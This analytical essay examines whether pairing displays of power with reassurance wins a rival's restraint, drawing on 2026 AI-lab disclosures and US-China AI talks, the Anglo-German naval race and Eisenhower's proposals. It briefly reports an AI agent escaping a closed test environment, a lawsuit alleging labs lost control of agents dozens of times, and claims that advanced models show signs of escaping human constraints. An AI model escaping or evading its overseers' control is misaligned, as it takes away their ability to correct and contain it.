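Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI tried to reassure people with a joint statement on 5 December. The companies wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and kept their methods secret. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026) reported that they also restricted access to the findings and hurried to add safeguards against their models being used for such attacks. Both companies will now move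 their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

The companies went to the government first, using the kind of confidential channel that Ding's model supports. Their public statement still revealed to every capable laboratory that AI can find weaknesses in today's encryption, and it narrowed the search by ruling out the new standards.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the companies cite, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Her reason, given in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), is that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this view. A pause makes much more sense if China would have to steal the results than if Chinese researchers could soon find them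 on their own.

It is too early to judge how rivals will respond. The NSA issued its warning only days ago, and a foreign intelligence agency that found the same weaknesses would want to keep them secret. So far the visible response has been defensive, with companies moving to new encryption faster.

### Did any announcement lead to restraint?

Several American decisions in 2026 involved restraint, but in none of them did a competitor back down from a stronger rival. Anthropic restricted its own model, and the government restricted American companies. The requested pause in cryptography research comes closest to an example, because it followed reports of what the models could do. But the request came from the companies' own government, which worried about what a foreign rival might gain.

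After its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI also wrote that its goals "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". It had just succeeded, so it was not giving up because a rival was strong, and it announced no delay. Its leaders proposed shared limits on AI in November.

An essay published that month in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is a more interesting candidate for a rival's response. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

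American events could have influenced the essay, but the timing doesn't show which one did. The essay appeared seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the Hugging Face breach and the Navier–Stokes proof both happened in between. The breach fits the essay's concern about loss of control better than Anthropic's display of hacking ability does. Chinese officials may also have reached these views through their own research.

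Publishing an essay also does not mean that China has decided to slow down. Its economic planning agency did promise on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such rules could delay Chinese models but also make companies more confident about using them. China also has a competitive reason to stress AI's dangers, because a country whose best models are some months behind would gain from an agreement that slowed the leader.

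## Why reassurance from a stronger side is hard to believe

A rival that holds back after seeing a display of strength is trusting the stronger side not to take advantage. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, pointed out in 1966 that every threat needs a promise to go with it. His example, quoted by Cebul and colleagues, is that "One more step and I shoot" can stop people only if they believe they will be safe once they stop.

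A state that would probably win a war can threaten one more credibly, but the same strength makes its promises harder to believe, because it could make a new demand after the rival has given way. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly describes a version of this problem that he calls the assurance dilemma, in which whatever a government does to strengthen its threat also weakens its promise not to punish a rival that complies. American threats have worked between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how scholars count, and stronger states generally have got what they demanded in only 36% of cases. Doubtful promises may not be the main reason for these low success rates, since governments often make open threats only after quieter pressure has failed. But American governments do seem to neglect assurances. Pauly counts an average of thirteen times as many threats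 as assurances in their published national security strategies since 1987.

### What a gesture has to cost

A dangerous state can promise restraint as easily as a harmless one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, therefore looks at costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. He finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

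Suppose a state has shown off a new missile, and its rival can't tell whether the state wants only security or wants to expand. The state could publicly scrap some of its missiles. For each missile scrapped, a security seeker loses 1 point because it becomes a little less safe, while an expansionist loses 3 because it also gives up a chance of conquest. If the gesture persuades the rival to stop arming, a security seeker gains 6 points. An expansionist gains 9 because it can exploit a rival that has lowered its guard.

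| Missiles scrapped | Security seeker's net gain if believed | Expansionist's net gain if believed | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | Both |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Both |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | Security seeker only |
| 5 | 1 | −6 | Security seeker only |
| 7 | −1 | −12 | Neither |

If the stronger side scraps only one or two missiles, a sensible rival learns nothing and keeps arming, because an expansionist would make the same cut. Scrapping seven would convince the rival, but even a security seeker would rather keep the missiles and accept the rival's distrust. Only a cut of four or five would both convince the rival and be worth making for a security seeker.

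A stronger side has to give up more to reassure its rival. If it owns four missiles that it could never use, scrapping those is no sacrifice whatever its aims, so it must scrap eight or nine to send the same message. If an expansionist valued a rival's trust at more than 15, it would copy every cut that a security seeker would be willing to make, and no cut could reassure the rival.

### Starting with something small

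Kydd's answer to deep distrust is to start with a less important issue. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present his model as a game with two rounds, in each of which both sides choose whether to cooperate. A security seeker gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other side, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other side exploits it. An expansionist has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 for exploiting the other side and 1 for mutual cooperation. In the first round, these payoffs are multiplied by a, the importance of the first issue relative to the second.

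Let t be the probability, in each side's eyes, that the other is a security seeker, and suppose it is below one half. A side that cooperates first and wins trust can expect to gain 2t in the second round, whatever its aims. Cooperating first costs an expansionist a, because it always does better by refusing. It costs a security seeker only a(1 − 2t) on average, because it prefers to cooperate when the other side does. A first step therefore tells the two apart when a is between

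2t and 2t/(1 − 2t).

If each side thinks the other has a one in three chance of being harmless, the first issue can matter from two-thirds as much as the second to twice as much. If the chance is one in ten, the first issue must matter between 20% and 25% as much as the second. Kydd is right that some suitable first step always exists in this game, but very distrustful governments would have to choose one from a tiny range without knowing the numbers.

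Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly undergraduates, play the game for money. They told players the chance that their partner was a security seeker, and varied both that chance and the first-round stakes. Cooperation was better evidence of good intentions when it was riskier. Security seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were in the middle, as Kydd predicts.

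But they managed it much less often than his model implies. Even at the best stakes, only a little over 40% of these pairs cooperated in the second round. The rate rose to 54% when players had the most reason to trust each other. Many players were so suspicious that they reduced their own expected earnings. In one high-trust version, a security seeker could expect $0.91 from cooperating first and $0.65 from refusing.

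Real officials may look at more than the cost of a gesture. *Getting Your Message Across*, a Boston College dissertation, argues that costly-signal theory cannot explain why policymakers believe some costly gestures and not others. According to the dissertation, they look at whether the foreign leader is risking his or her own political position.

### How Americans judged a promise from China

Cebul and colleagues measured how power affects belief in both the threat and the promise. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the president during a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens "more active measures" if the United States refuses, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute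 is over.

The researchers randomly varied two facts. Respondents read that either China or the United States had military superiority in the area. They also read that China had either kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. Each question had five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", scored from 0 to 4. Scores for the second question are reversed, so a higher number means more faith in China's promise. A third question, with four answers, measured willingness to resist.

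| What respondents read | Belief in the threat | Belief in the promise | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.397 | −0.181 | −0.184 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | −0.005 | +0.340 | −0.287 |

One point is the difference between adjacent answers, such as "likely" and "as likely as not". Chinese superiority lowered the average belief in the promise from 1.99 to 1.81, less than a fifth of a point. A record of restraint raised it by about a third of a point but had no detectable effect on belief in the threat.

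The effect of power on the promise's credibility is the least certain of these results. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2020) apply a strict correction for running several tests, and the effect then narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. It meets the threshold when the analysis also accounts for respondents' backgrounds.

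Strength still helped China on balance. It raised the credibility of China's threat by more than twice as much as it lowered the credibility of its promise, so people became less willing to resist. Among the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a degree, whom the researchers consider more like policymakers, the drop in resistance was not statistically significant, perhaps only because the group was small.

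The survey probably overstates the effect of a good record. Respondents who read that China had kept its agreement also read that Vietnam was grateful, while the others read that Vietnam doubted China would ever be satisfied. Both groups therefore read a judgment of China's character as well as an account of its record. They also couldn't say whether the United States should build more ships, although a real government could give up the islands and then arm so that it never had to give way again.

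### Why honest states hold back

A record of good behavior is also weaker evidence of good intentions when a state is growing stronger, as a side that reveals a new capability often is. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough not to care about opposition. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China was cooperating because it shared their aims or because it wanted to keep growing unopposed.

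Proving strength often requires less sacrifice than proving restraint. A determined state that buys missiles to show its resolve can use them if war comes, whereas a peaceful state that scraps missiles becomes more vulnerable to every other country, including those outside the dispute. Yoder argues that honest states therefore avoid the most convincing gestures, which makes it easier for dishonest states to pass as peaceful with small ones.

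A reassuring gesture may also concern the wrong issue. A state can be harmless on trade but dangerous on territory, and a hostile state will claim that its aggressive moves concern only issues its rival cares little about.

### Sharing discoveries to stop a race

A leader can make its promise more believable by leaving the laggard able to punish it for cheating. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models such a bargain between two states developing AI. In the model, ordinary discoveries bring each state some benefit, but research can also cause accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce a transformative AI that gives its owner a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the loser.

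Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing. The leader is sure to reach the transformative technology first, and the laggard gets tested knowledge without doing the research. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

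In one example, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard won't give up because its chance of overtaking is too good. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. In that example, the harm from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. When Stafford and Trager cut that harm to a quarter, the laggard would accept the pact at any distance, but the leader was no longer afraid enough of losing to share.

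The value of ordinary discoveries matters too. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a pact, which is the discouragement effect again. If they are worth a great deal, both sides race whatever the gap. A medium-sized gap is needed when their value is between these extremes, unless accidents are so harmful that even a leader that is far ahead will share to prevent them.

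Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. A laggard that is paid but learns nothing falls further behind every year, until the leader can safely stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

The pact can work despite some secrecy. For some parameter values in the model, a laggard gains nothing from secret research even if the leader can't detect it, because research is expensive and an accident would reveal it. The pact can also work when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, as long as the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule.

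Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and countries without such weapons insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return. But Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. Knowledge given to a laggard as a reward for staying out of a race may therefore also help it rejoin.

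A deeper problem is that the game ends when one side gets the transformative technology, and neither side can act after that. The pact gives the leader a reason to be honest only until then, so it doesn't protect a laggard whose main fear is what the winner will do with its power.

### What a reassuring disclosure would contain

To calm a rival, a state or company that displays its strength would also have to reveal some limit on that strength that the rival can check. A state might keep its missile launchers where satellites can count them, for example. But inspectors who confirm a weapon's limits also learn a lot about what it can do. Tirpitz apparently refused British inspections in 1909 for this reason.

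The limit must also make the revealing side give up something it would badly want if it had hostile aims. The rival would learn very little if that side scrapped obsolete weapons or promised not to build something that doesn't work yet.

The rival also needs a benefit that continues only while it shows restraint, such as the flow of discoveries in the pact. A single advance payment would not work, because the rival could take the money and keep racing.

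Even a generous offer may fail if the side making it does not control what happens next. Pauly finds that governments under threat often face several opponents or demands, and see no point in satisfying one if they will suffer anyway. In the 1980s, South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. An AI company has a similar problem because it can promise its own restraint, but not that of its government or competitors.

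### The danger of exploitation

Offensive realists hold that states can hardly ever be confident of each other's intentions. They argue that any gesture large enough to reassure a rival would also endanger the state making it if the rival turned out to be hostile. An aggressive rival may also take restraint as a sign of weakness, as in the deterrence model.

Kydd replies that states can start with an issue on which a loss would be tolerable. A rival that exploits a small concession reveals its intentions before anyone has risked a large one. Reassurance also doesn't require a state to disarm. Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* treats it as a complement to deterrence, and in the survey by Cebul and colleagues, a record of restraint did not make China's threat less believable. A benefit that depends on the rival's restraint is safer still, because the revealing side can withdraw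 it.

This reply is weaker against a patient rival that is growing stronger, because the rival can cooperate on every small issue and wait for the large one. Yoder suggests that the other side could maintain limited opposition whatever the rival does, so that the rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. But this would also deny a sincere rival part of its reward for cooperating. Starting small is least useful when the last step matters far more than all the earlier ones, as it would if the first country to build a transformative AI could dominate the rest.

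## Attempts to pair displays of strength with reassurance, 1906 to 2026

Britain first offered to build fewer dreadnoughts in July 1906, five months before Portsmouth dockyard finished HMS Dreadnought, the first of them. The new Liberal government wanted to spend less on arms and hoped other countries would do the same.

### Britain and the Hague Conference

Edmund Robertson, a junior navy minister, explained the cuts to the House of Commons in a debate recorded in Hansard, the official report of Parliament's proceedings:

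| New ships for 1906–07 | Original programme | Revised programme |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | 4 | 3 |
| Ocean-going destroyers | 5 | 2 |
| Coastal destroyers | 12 | 12 |
| Submarines | 12 | 8 |
| Total eventual cost | £9.3 million | £6.8 million |

An international peace conference was due to meet at The Hague, and Britain wanted it to discuss limits on arms. Robertson therefore also announced plans for the following year. Britain would build two large armoured ships instead of four, adding a third only if the arms proposals at The Hague failed. It would start these ships late in the year to show the conference its good faith.

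The cuts were real, but Robertson had to persuade MPs that they were harmless. He said that the navy's professional heads had unanimously recommended them, that its strength was "overwhelming", and that foreign navies had made less progress than expected. Any German who read the speech would learn that Britain was giving up ships it did not need. Each of the three remaining battleships would also be 600 tons heavier than Dreadnought.

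Arthur Lee, whose 1905 speech about striking first had alarmed the Kaiser, attacked Robertson's plan from the opposition benches. He said that people in "more than one influential quarter" abroad suspected a worldwide empire of trying to restrict its rivals' legitimate growth. He also asked who would decide how strong each country should be, and how anyone would enforce the decision. The war minister had just promised to lead the way in disarmament, then almost immediately announced a larger force for service overseas. Lee wanted the ships restored, so he had a motive to stress foreign suspicion, but his questions about enforcement were good and the plan did not answer them.

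The conditional ship was a cleverer offer than the cut, because Britain could still build it if other countries did not reciprocate its restraint. In May 1907 the MP Carlyon Bellairs calculated that a third of that year's armoured tonnage depended on the Hague conference, according to Hansard (1907). But Britain would drop the ship only if that conference of many countries succeeded. Germany could have cut its own programme and still faced the third ship because another country had blocked an agreement.

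Chancellor Bülow had already given Germany's answer on 30 April. He told the Reichstag that the British, American and Spanish governments meant well, but that his own had found no formula that would overcome the well-known difficulties of limiting arms. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) reported that he thought a discussion might even do harm. Germany would attend the conference, leave the subject to more hopeful governments, and perhaps consider any conclusion they reached.

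An MP asked the prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, whether he would now start the third battleship immediately. He replied that Bülow had tried to avoid embarrassing other countries and Britain would do likewise, so he would say nothing more about shipbuilding for the moment (Hansard, 1907). Starting the ship at once would have looked like a punishment for a polite refusal, but waiting made the condition less of a threat. Builders began the third ship, HMS Vanguard, in April 1908.

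At The Hague on 17 August 1907, Britain made a more modest offer to share its warship building plans and their costs each year with any country that did the same. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, explained in Hansard (1908) that the offer was based on the assumption that the great powers' naval programmes depended partly on one another. Six months after the offer, he was still waiting for other countries to take part, though he said it would "hold good at any time".

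In this exchange Britain would have revealed very little new, since the government already published its naval estimates for Parliament. Britain would also have learned little about Germany, whose navy laws set the number of ships years ahead. Bellairs complained that the Admiralty had no reliable information about the guns of six large German ships. A list of names and prices would not have described the guns or shown when shipyards really began work, and it was uncertainty about when work began that caused the panic of 1909.

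Britain ordered only two large ships for 1908, but Germany still raised its own annual rate to four. A supporter of the deterrence model could argue that Germany took British restraint for weakness, but German domestic politics alone can explain the increase. The British cuts clearly failed to secure German restraint, and they left Britain more exposed to the next alarm.

### The Haldane mission and the naval holiday

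By 1912 Britain had won the shipbuilding contest but was paying heavily for it. In February its war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin, where the government was preparing another navy law. The law would add three battleships over several years and enough sailors to keep much more of the fleet ready for action.

German leaders were prepared to slow construction of the new ships if Britain promised to stay neutral in any European war that Germany had not started. Britain would promise only not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The British thought the German terms would require them to accept a larger German fleet as the starting point and perhaps stand aside while Germany defeated France. German leaders, in turn, saw the British terms as giving up their one means of putting pressure on Britain in exchange for a promise with little practical value.

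Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because neither government would sign anything to its own disadvantage. Britain wanted to stabilize the competition at the lowest possible level so it could keep a clear superiority more cheaply. The German government it was trying to reassure was divided. Chancellors and most civilian diplomats wanted better relations, but Tirpitz, who had the most to lose, could veto any agreement on ships.

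In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who now ran the Admiralty, suggested a "naval holiday". He told Parliament that if Britain and Germany began no large ships in 1913, Germany would build three fewer and Britain five fewer. He repeated the idea in 1913. The Kaiser replied privately that such an arrangement was possible only between allies.

Germany refused the naval holiday even though it would have kept the country slightly closer to Britain in capital ships. At the end of 1912 Germany had 23 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, 68% of Britain's 34. During 1913 it began three more and Britain began six, which left Germany at 65%. But a holiday would have interrupted the timetable that Tirpitz had spent 15 years trying to put beyond the Reichstag's control, and if the Reichstag skipped one year's ships, it might skip another's. Idle shipyards would also have dismissed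 skilled workers. Britain had the same worry about its yards, but its government already decided its building programme year by year.

Under Churchill's offer, each side could have counted the other's ships on the slipways, although the reports of 1909 had shown that builders could collect materials early. Each could also have resumed building if the other cheated. But Churchill made the offer in public and expected Germany to refuse, and Bönker dismisses the later talk of holidays as propaganda. Because the offer was useful to Churchill even if Germany rejected it, Germany could learn little from it about his intentions.

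### Atoms for Peace and Open Skies

President Eisenhower combined strength and reassurance in a single speech. On 8 December 1953 he told the United Nations that the United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests, and that its stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He then proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, medicine and farming.

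The United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about a tenth as many. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. An offer that would strengthen the side making it is weak evidence of good intentions, however sincere Eisenhower was about peaceful uses.

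The Soviet government replied on 21 December that it was willing to talk. But it objected that countries would set aside only a small part of their material and go on making bombs with the rest, and it proposed that they all promise unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons. That promise would have been impossible to verify, and it would have most disadvantaged the side that relied on nuclear weapons to offset a smaller army. In April 1954 the Soviet government correctly added in a note that power stations could also produce material for bombs. By then the United States had tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and Soviet planners probably learned more from that test than from the speech.

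Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined in 1957. Membership did not require either country to limit its own weapons, and the arms race did not slow. The American stockpile grew to about 18,000 weapons by 1960, and the Soviet Union kept building too.

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's militaries. Under "Open Skies", they would exchange complete plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The United States would have given up some secrecy, but anyone could already buy American maps and read about many American bases in newspapers. The Soviet Union hid far more, and secrecy protected it from attack.

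Nikita Khrushchev told Eisenhower that day that the plan was a form of spying. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, objected in a letter of 19 September that the flights would leave out American bases and forces in other countries, and that photographs alone would not reduce anyone's weapons. Soviet leaders had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had approved the U-2 spy plane eight months before the speech, and the plane first flew within two weeks after it.

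Photographs would also have shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer bombers than Americans feared, a drawback of inspection that Bulganin did not mention. A weaker side may value secrecy because it hides weakness, so inspection can calm the stronger side while making the weaker one feel more exposed. The Soviet government had itself proposed a different kind of inspection in May 1955, with control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields. These posts could warn of an invasion without giving the Americans a list of targets.

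### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Companies have less to fear from inspection than a state worried about a nuclear attack, but they have trade secrets to protect. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures the company had kept private since at least 2019. They measure perplexity, or how well a model that has not yet gone through the later stages of training predicts the next fragment of text. The scores are logarithms, and lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

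Pachocki proposed that companies commit to a first limit and cross it only after reaching a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It gave competition between countries as one reason to keep developing AI, and human control as a reason to limit it.

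They also pointed to a sacrifice OpenAI had made in September, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But a competitor could not check how long the pause lasted or how far it set OpenAI back. OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to competitors, since it needed to find out how the agent had escaped. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI will sometimes stop for its own safety than that it would hold back to reassure Anthropic.

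The essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. It also had readers besides competitors. Two weeks earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of AI agents at least 80 times during testing. A company facing such a lawsuit has good reason to show courts and legislators that it is serious about controlling its AI.

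Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own curve and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He called the measure an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks for setting limits, partly because it does not capture reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both score about 0.904 on the measure, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. If companies limited only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into the later one, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

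The two companies' scores are not comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own private code and divides text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word, which makes each one easier to predict. If it used 30% more, a model that would score 0.91 by OpenAI's method would score 0.70 by Anthropic's, so a shared limit of 0.70 would stop Anthropic at roughly the level of GPT-4o while OpenAI carried on. Davidmanheim notes that Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, and companies could solve this problem by scoring the same text per character. They would then have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

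### Do published scores reassure a rival or give it a target?

Kaplan's reply is more encouraging than the response to Britain's 1907 offer to exchange plans, which no country took up. Anthropic answered one disclosure with another in 12 days. But it shared information without offering to slow down, and so did OpenAI when it published its curve.

The figures could also encourage competitors. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks advances in the first stage of training could come as soon as 2027. A company that reads this learns roughly how much better its own models must become and what it might gain. In this way, the warning is much like the news that GPT-3 was possible. Because the scores come from different tests, a competitor can see how fast OpenAI and Anthropic have been improving but not how far apart they are.

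Anthropic evidently thinks more detailed information would speed up other companies. In October 2026 it gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was accelerating its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

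An outside evaluator still partly solves the problem that inspection gives away secrets, because competitors can learn the conclusion without seeing the evidence. But they have to trust the evaluator, and even METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret some of what they had seen. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access like that of its own risk staff. They are to monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company uses its computing power. Such monitoring comes closer to checking restraint than a perplexity score does. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also nearly agreed to test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

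Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company has already given up revenue and "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes bears such costs, but says it doesn't always. He also argues that a company that races to build superintelligence while setting an example of good practice encourages others to copy both.

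Chinese companies have even less reason to feel reassured. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. His follow-up supported bills to restrain China. American competitors might read his proposals as an offer to slow down together, but readers in Beijing could see them as a plan to slow down without losing the lead, much as Lee said foreigners viewed Britain's disarmament proposals in 1906.

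### Official talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, mostly what to do when something goes wrong. American officials wanted the talks to cover cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

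Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two countries held the dialogue within their regular trade negotiations. It was the first under that arrangement, though officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement linked a capability to restraint, but the two countries gave up little if neither intended to let a machine make those decisions.

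President Trump met Xi in Washington a few days after the New York talks. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) added that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Neither mentioned a limit on what either country would build.

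In public, however, Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of Xi's main requests that week was looser American controls on chips. The United States would have given up something by agreeing, and China could have checked the concession by counting deliveries. But it would also have helped China compete, and nobody announced a Chinese promise of restraint in return.

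Both sides also had other reasons to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and weaknesses. That is a sensible way to persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read the argument too, and it resembles Khrushchev's objection to Open Skies. Twelve days before Bessent's meeting, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

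A channel for incidents could still be worth having. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said it required only shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). It could stop a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack. But it has to work in an emergency, and in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expected the competition to change little, since companies would keep pressing for an advantage. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

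### How the offers compare

The table applies the conditions for credible reassurance to each offer:

| Offer | Cost to the side offering it | Could the rival check? | Did the benefit depend on the rival's restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cuts, 1906 | Some ships, which the navy said it could spare | Yes | No |
| Conditional third ship, 1907 | One large ship | Yes | Partly, through the conference |
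| Yearly exchange of plans, 1907 | Very little | Partly | Exchange only, not restraint |
| Naval holiday, 1912–13 | A year's large ships | Mostly | Yes |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | Little relative to the stockpile | Contributions yes, remaining bombs no | Contributions only |
| Open Skies, 1955 | Some secrecy | Yes | Exchange only, not restraint |
| OpenAI's pause and proposed limits, 2026 | Unknown for the pause, undecided for the limits | Not yet | Pause no, limits undecided |
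| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Very little | Undecided | No |

The naval holiday met these conditions better than the other offers, but it still failed. It came after 14 years of competition, asked Germany to accept second place, and needed the approval of an admiral whose life's work was the fleet. Even a well-designed offer may be unacceptable if the weaker side objects more to being in second place than to the danger of the race. The Soviet Union was more willing to join the International Atomic Energy Agency because membership did not restrict its weapons.

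The German and Soviet refusals are also weak evidence of how the two governments privately judged the offers. Bülow was addressing the Reichstag, and Bulganin's letter was part of a public contest for world opinion. A government that believed the offer but wanted to keep building would have given much the same answer. Tirpitz's veto is better evidence because it shows that important people in Berlin wanted an agreement. British offers may therefore have persuaded some Germans without changing what Germany built.

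For AI, researchers would need internal schedules from before and after 22 November to tell whether a company delayed a training run because it believed a competitor would do the same. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes those schedules.
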